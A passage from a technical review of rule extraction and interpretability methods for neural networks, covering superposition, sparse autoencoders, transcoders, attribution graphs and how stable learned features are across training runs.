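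Single neurons do worse. "h₁ is above 0.5" identifies wheels and "h₂ is below −0.5" identifies fur, but together these two splits reveal nothing about water. A photograph of water gives the same two truth values as an empty one, wheels with water give the same values as wheels alone, and fur with water the same as fur alone. Other splits would not solve the problem, because two splits have only four combinations and there are seven cases. A correct rule for water needs three splits:

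- Water if h₁ < −1.5, or if h₁ < 1.5 and h₂ > 0.5.

Someone who read this rule would probably take it for two unrelated conditions.

If a photograph showed all three concepts, their effects on the two neurons would cancel and both activations would be 0, the same as for a photograph showing none of them. Packing three concepts into two neurons this way therefore works only if photographs rarely show all three.

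### A preliminary test with principal components

Odense ran the same search for M-of-N rules on the digit networks using principal components as inputs instead of single neurons. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a layer's activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on.

The softmax layer of the autoencoder-trained network became much easier to describe, although the search had previously found no accurate rules of any length for it. The softmax layers of the end-to-end networks, which previously had short and accurate rules, became about as hard to describe as the autoencoder-trained network's had been. The other layers mostly changed very little. Odense called the results "intriguing, but inconclusive".

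The two-neuron example shows how such an exchange can happen. If its seven cases are equally common, the principal components are h₁ + h₂ and h₂ − h₁. The second is the direction for water, so the rule for water now needs only one test. But the rules for wheels and fur, which each needed one test on a neuron, now each need two alternatives. For wheels, these are h₁ + h₂ > 1.5 or h₂ − h₁ < −1.5.

Odense's test shows that the choice of propositions can decide whether a layer has short rules, since the networks and their answers stayed the same. It gives much less support to the idea that hidden layers store concepts as distributed patterns, because the rules for those layers hardly improved. Principal components may also be the wrong directions, because they follow variation, and a layer's activations could vary a lot with something like the thickness of the pen strokes without any effect on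 the answer. A layer of 128 neurons also has at most 128 principal components, so the method cannot separate more concepts than there are neurons.

Odense also expected principal components to make the search more reliable, because searching in order of weight can miss the best rule when inputs are correlated, and principal components are uncorrelated. However, the supporting proof assumes that every combination of input values is equally likely, which may not be true even when the inputs are uncorrelated.

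As a next step, Odense proposed learning the directions. A program would put an adjustable linear transformation in front of the extracted rules, tune it by gradient descent until the rules matched the network as often as possible, then extract new rules and repeat.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Most later work on directions comes from research on language models. It starts from superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in very small networks in 2022. Superposition would explain why many neurons are "polysemantic", meaning they respond to several unrelated things, as h₁ and h₂ do. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* adds that superposition makes the MLP layers of transformers, the ordinary layers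 of neurons between the attention layers, especially hard to interpret.

In 2023, groups led by Trenton Bricken and Hoagy Cunningham used sparse autoencoders to look for such directions in language models. Adly Templeton and colleagues applied the method to a leading commercial model in 2024.

A sparse autoencoder is very different from the stacked autoencoders in earlier sections, whose layers become part of the final network. A sparse autoencoder is a dictionary for one layer of a network that someone has already trained, and it leaves that network unchanged. It has a single hidden layer, usually much wider than the layer it describes, whose neurons researchers call features. It approximates the recorded activations x as

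x ≈ Σⱼ fⱼdⱼ, with fⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ·x + bⱼ)

where dⱼ is the direction of feature j and fⱼ is its strength. Training chooses the directions dⱼ, the weights eⱼ and the biases bⱼ to keep the squared error low while a penalty keeps most features at zero. A common variant, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k strongest features for each input.

For the two-neuron example, a dictionary could set the strength of wheels to ReLU(2h₁ + h₂)/5, of water to ReLU(h₂ − h₁)/2 and of fur to ReLU(−h₁ − 2h₂)/5. If only water is present, the strengths are 0, 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is exact. If wheels and water are both present, the right features are active, with strengths 0.8, 0.5 and 0, but the reconstructed activations are 1.1 and 1.3 instead of 1 and 2.

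Sparse features are convenient for rule extraction because most of them are exactly zero for any given input. "This feature is active" can therefore serve as a proposition in a rule, with no need to search for a threshold on its activation.

### Rules for attention features

The work closest to traditional rule extraction is *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025), which extracts rules from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Each of the model's attention layers consists of several heads. At each position in a text, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, then adds up information from them in proportion to the weights. Each weight depends on how well a "query" from the current token (a word or part of a word) fits a "key" from the token being weighted.

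Friedman and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on the output of each head, and used an existing one with 24,576 features for the input. For each output feature, they looked for pairs of input features in which the key feature draws attention from the query feature and also promotes the output feature. They describe three types of rule:

- **Skip-gram rules** require one feature earlier in the text and another at the current position. One output feature is active when "If" comes earlier and the current token is "then".
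- **Absence rules** add an exception. Another feature is active at the end of a web address, when "://" comes earlier and the current token is "com", unless "twitter" also appears.
- **Counting rules** depend on how often something occurs. A third feature becomes more active as the word "games" is repeated.

From about 600 million possible pairs of input features, the program selects 10,000 for each output feature by taking the 100 keys that promote it most and the 100 best queries for each key. It then ranks these pairs by their effect on a small set of texts. The final description is a DNF in which each conjunction has two literals, so one matching pair is enough to predict that the output feature is active.

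About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most of the features well. Features in higher layers needed more rules, and those rules were less accurate. Exceptions were common even in the first layer, where more than a quarter of the features had an absence rule. When Friedman and colleagues inserted a blocking word into texts, the output feature became weaker. A researcher who looked only at texts that activate a feature would miss these exceptions.

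The test was easier than real use because it compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with an equal number of random texts in which it was inactive. If a rule correctly identifies 90 percent of active cases and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of inactive ones, 90 percent of its positive predictions are right on a balanced test. But if the feature is active at only one token in 100, 10,000 tokens produce 90 correct positive predictions and 990 false alarms, so only 8 percent of the positive predictions are right. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their test favours rules that find most active cases over rules that avoid false alarms.

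The rules also leave out much of the model. They describe single attention heads and leave out the MLP layers. Each rule covers one pair of features at a time, although attention adds up the contributions of many pairs. The output features have no formal description of their own. Friedman and colleagues did not chain the rules through the layers, but they expect that doing so would make the lists of rules longer and more complex.

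Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, obtained complete logic programs for image classifiers. They replaced the last layer of a vision transformer with a layer of concept neurons. Training pushed each activation towards 0 or 1, kept most neurons inactive, and made images of the same class produce similar patterns. A learning program then generated rules that use these neurons as conditions and allow exceptions, as NeSyFOLD does with filters. The classifier was about 5 percent more accurate than the standard transformer. But because the concept layer is new, the rules describe the modified classifier and do not show whether the original network contained the same concepts.

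### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues tried to explain a whole language model's answers. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so a transcoder can replace the layer. In their cross-layer version, each feature can also contribute to the outputs of all later MLP layers. They trained dictionaries with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

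When the features replaced every MLP layer of the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same in about 50 percent of cases. The test included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher.

To explain a single answer, Ameisen and colleagues add back everything the transcoder missed and keep the attention weights fixed. The corrected model gives the same answer as the original, but only for that input, because the corrections are input-specific (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026). An attribution graph then shows how strongly each active feature affects the others and the answer. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completed the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for saying the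 word's first letter, and these promote "DAG".

Such a graph is a set of weighted sums for one prompt. To turn it into logical rules, someone would still have to find which combinations of features are enough to activate the next one, as KT did for neurons. Some connections between features hold for every prompt, and the ones for addition look much like rules. In Haiku, a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 promotes a feature for saying a number ending in 5. Outside arithmetic, Ameisen and colleagues mostly found these general connections difficult to understand.

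The replacement score measures how much a graph explains. It is the share of the influence from the prompt to the answer that passes only through features, never through a correction. One representative graph scored 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with separate transcoders for each layer. Completeness, a more lenient measure that gives credit for partly explained paths, was 0.80 and 0.78 respectively.

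The graphs are also large. Removing the least important features cuts the number of features by a factor of about ten and completeness by about 20 percent, but hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections often remain. In one example, reducing the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

Thrun's warning about accumulating errors applies to these graphs too. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the corrected model and the original, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers.

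Because the attention weights are fixed, the graphs do not show why the model attends to one token over another. Haiku correctly chose option B in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer to a feature for the text after "(B)", but not to whatever identified 1945 as the right year. The graphs also include only active features by default, so they would omit an exception that depends on something being absent, like the one for "twitter".

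More recent work has reduced some of these gaps. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrained GPT-2 to attend to fewer tokens. In the resulting graphs, explaining 90 percent of an average connection took 16.1 times fewer token pairs than in the ordinary model. Like other retraining, this changes the network. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) tested a transcoder design that allocates its active features dynamically across layers. On 100 prompts, it raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008 over Per-Layer TopK with the same number of active features. Another design had the worst reconstructions but the second-highest replacement score, because it used 452 active features per token instead of 360. A higher score can therefore come from a longer explanation rather than a better one.

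### Neurons reconsidered

Two recent studies suggest that researchers gave up on single neurons in language models too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, noticed that earlier comparisons had used the outputs of MLP layers, which already mix the neurons together. Using the neurons' own activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller. When they also used a better method to estimate each neuron's importance, neuron circuits became as small and as faithful as circuits of sparse-autoencoder features.

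They tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on choosing between singular and plural verbs, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb when every other neuron in the MLP layers was set to its average activation. In a separate test, keeping just over 80 percent of the preference took about 100,000 connections, far too many to write as readable rules.

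Another circuit computed the capital of the state containing Dallas. Arora and colleagues found 257 important neurons and selected 23 with meaningful descriptions, which formed six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, but changing the "state" group never altered its top answer.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public transcoders and found many learned features whose input and output weights both closely matched those of a single neuron. These features made up a small part of most dictionaries but were active much more often than the rest. In the late layers of Google's Gemma models, they accounted for 58 percent of all feature activations in the smallest model and 83 percent in the largest.

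In early layers there were few or none. Neurons also missed specific concepts such as two-word phrases. For each of 1,500 phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the feature and the neuron that best detected it, then checked the text that activated each most strongly. The feature responded to the phrase in 75.6 percent of cases and the neuron in almost none. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as features when judged only by their strongest activations, but much harder when judged over their whole range of activations.

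In the late layers of a language model, it may therefore be reasonable to treat a single neuron as a proposition if its split is high enough, while early layers and narrow concepts seem to need directions. This roughly fits Odense's finding that the last layer of networks trained end to end has short rules about neurons, although those networks were tiny and classified images.

### Features that change from run to run

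If learned features are the concepts a network uses, retraining the dictionary from different random starting weights should find them again. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that only 30 percent of features recurred in a dictionary of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

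Shabalin and Piotrowski's counts show that the share falls as the dictionary grows:

| Features in the dictionary | Features that recur in another run | Recurring features that match a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 (30%) | 78% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 (13%) | 67% |
| 1 million | 22,000 (2%) | 48% |

They conclude that only neuron features recur across runs. The last column does not support such a strong claim, because more than half of the recurring features in the largest dictionary match no neuron.

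Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, are more optimistic. They trained 96 sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 features each on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs, but most features reappeared either nearly always or hardly ever. When Gerasimov and colleagues removed unstable features, the reconstruction and the model's predictions barely changed, even when they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Unstable features often responded to fragments of words or to punctuation.

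The unstable features were not pure noise, because as a group they covered nearly the same set of directions in every run. Similarly, two people can use different pairs of axes to describe the same position on a map. A rule about one of these features would mean nothing to someone with a different dictionary, but rules written with either dictionary might be equally accurate.

Features with matching directions may also differ in their effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends checking whether removing matched features has the same effect on the network's output. In the image model DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed this test rose between layers 6 and 11.

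### Concepts that split as the dictionary grows

The size of the dictionary also affects what its features mean. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" but found no feature that was active for all of them. Features became more specific as the dictionary grew. A narrow feature also sometimes takes over part of a broader one, so a feature for American cities might not activate for New York and Los Angeles.

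Splitting a concept into narrow features makes rules longer. If there are ten features, a literal about the concept becomes a list of ten alternatives, and a rule that joins two such concepts needs 100 conjunctions. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by grouping related features by hand, which is slow and probably loses information.

A feature may also track something simpler than its label suggests. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) argues that the pressure to use few features favours simple, recurring cues over concepts that take many forms. Many features selected for being more active in texts with reasoning were better explained by the wording. A rule about "reasoning" could then depend on little more than words such as "therefore", just as a rule may mention income when the network actually uses an applicant's district.

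### Reconstruction errors and splits

Splitting a neuron's activations into ranges loses their exact values. Dictionaries of features also lose information, because they reconstruct activations imperfectly. The largest dictionaries of Ameisen and colleagues had reconstruction errors of about 11.5 percent for the 18-layer model and 21.7 percent for Haiku. These figures measure errors in activations, so they are not comparable with the accuracy gaps of extracted rules.

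Agreement on the answer is a closer comparison, though still rough. The rules for the DBNs agreed with the networks on at most 84.7 percent of digit images on average, and the transcoder model agreed with the original on about half of the next tokens. Choosing the right token among thousands is much harder than choosing among ten digits, but the transcoder model kept the original attention layers and graded activations, while the DBN rules had to replace the whole network.

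Rules that treat a learned feature as either active or inactive therefore still ignore its strength, and this loss adds to the reconstruction error. The loss does no harm in the two-neuron example, because only the presence of each concept matters there. It might do harm in the work of Friedman and colleagues, who note that their true-or-false test may discard meaningful information.

Shabalin and Piotrowski's results suggest that reconstruction error is an imperfect guide to how well an approximation preserves a model's behaviour. They kept only the most active neurons in a Gemma model and trained a linear correction for the output. The reconstruction was much worse than a transcoder's, yet the model's predictions stayed closer to the original. Evidently, some of what transcoders reconstruct well has little effect on the model's behaviour.

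### A comparison on the same layer

None of these studies compares rules about neurons with equally long rules about learned features for the same layer. The third layer of Odense's digit networks would be a good place to start, because it has only 128 neurons and was the hardest to describe. Researchers could run the same rule search on four sets of inputs from the layer below: its neurons, its principal components, the features of a sparse autoencoder, and an equally large set of random directions. The random directions are necessary because a search through thousands of candidates will find some good rules by luck.

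The rules should have the same maximum length, and the test should use ordinary inputs instead of a balanced selection. Researchers should repeat the test with dictionaries of several sizes and from several runs. They should also run the network on the reconstructed activations alone. If its answers change, no rules about those features can fully describe the network.

If short rules about features were clearly more accurate in every run than equally short rules about neurons or random directions, the choice of neurons would explain at least part of the earlier failure. The features would also have to be understandable, since a three-literal rule is not really short if each literal is a weighted sum of hundreds of activations that nobody can describe. If the features did no better than the neurons, the more likely explanation would be the one Odense and d'Avila Garcez gave for this layer,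 that many weak inputs act together and no short rule can replace them.
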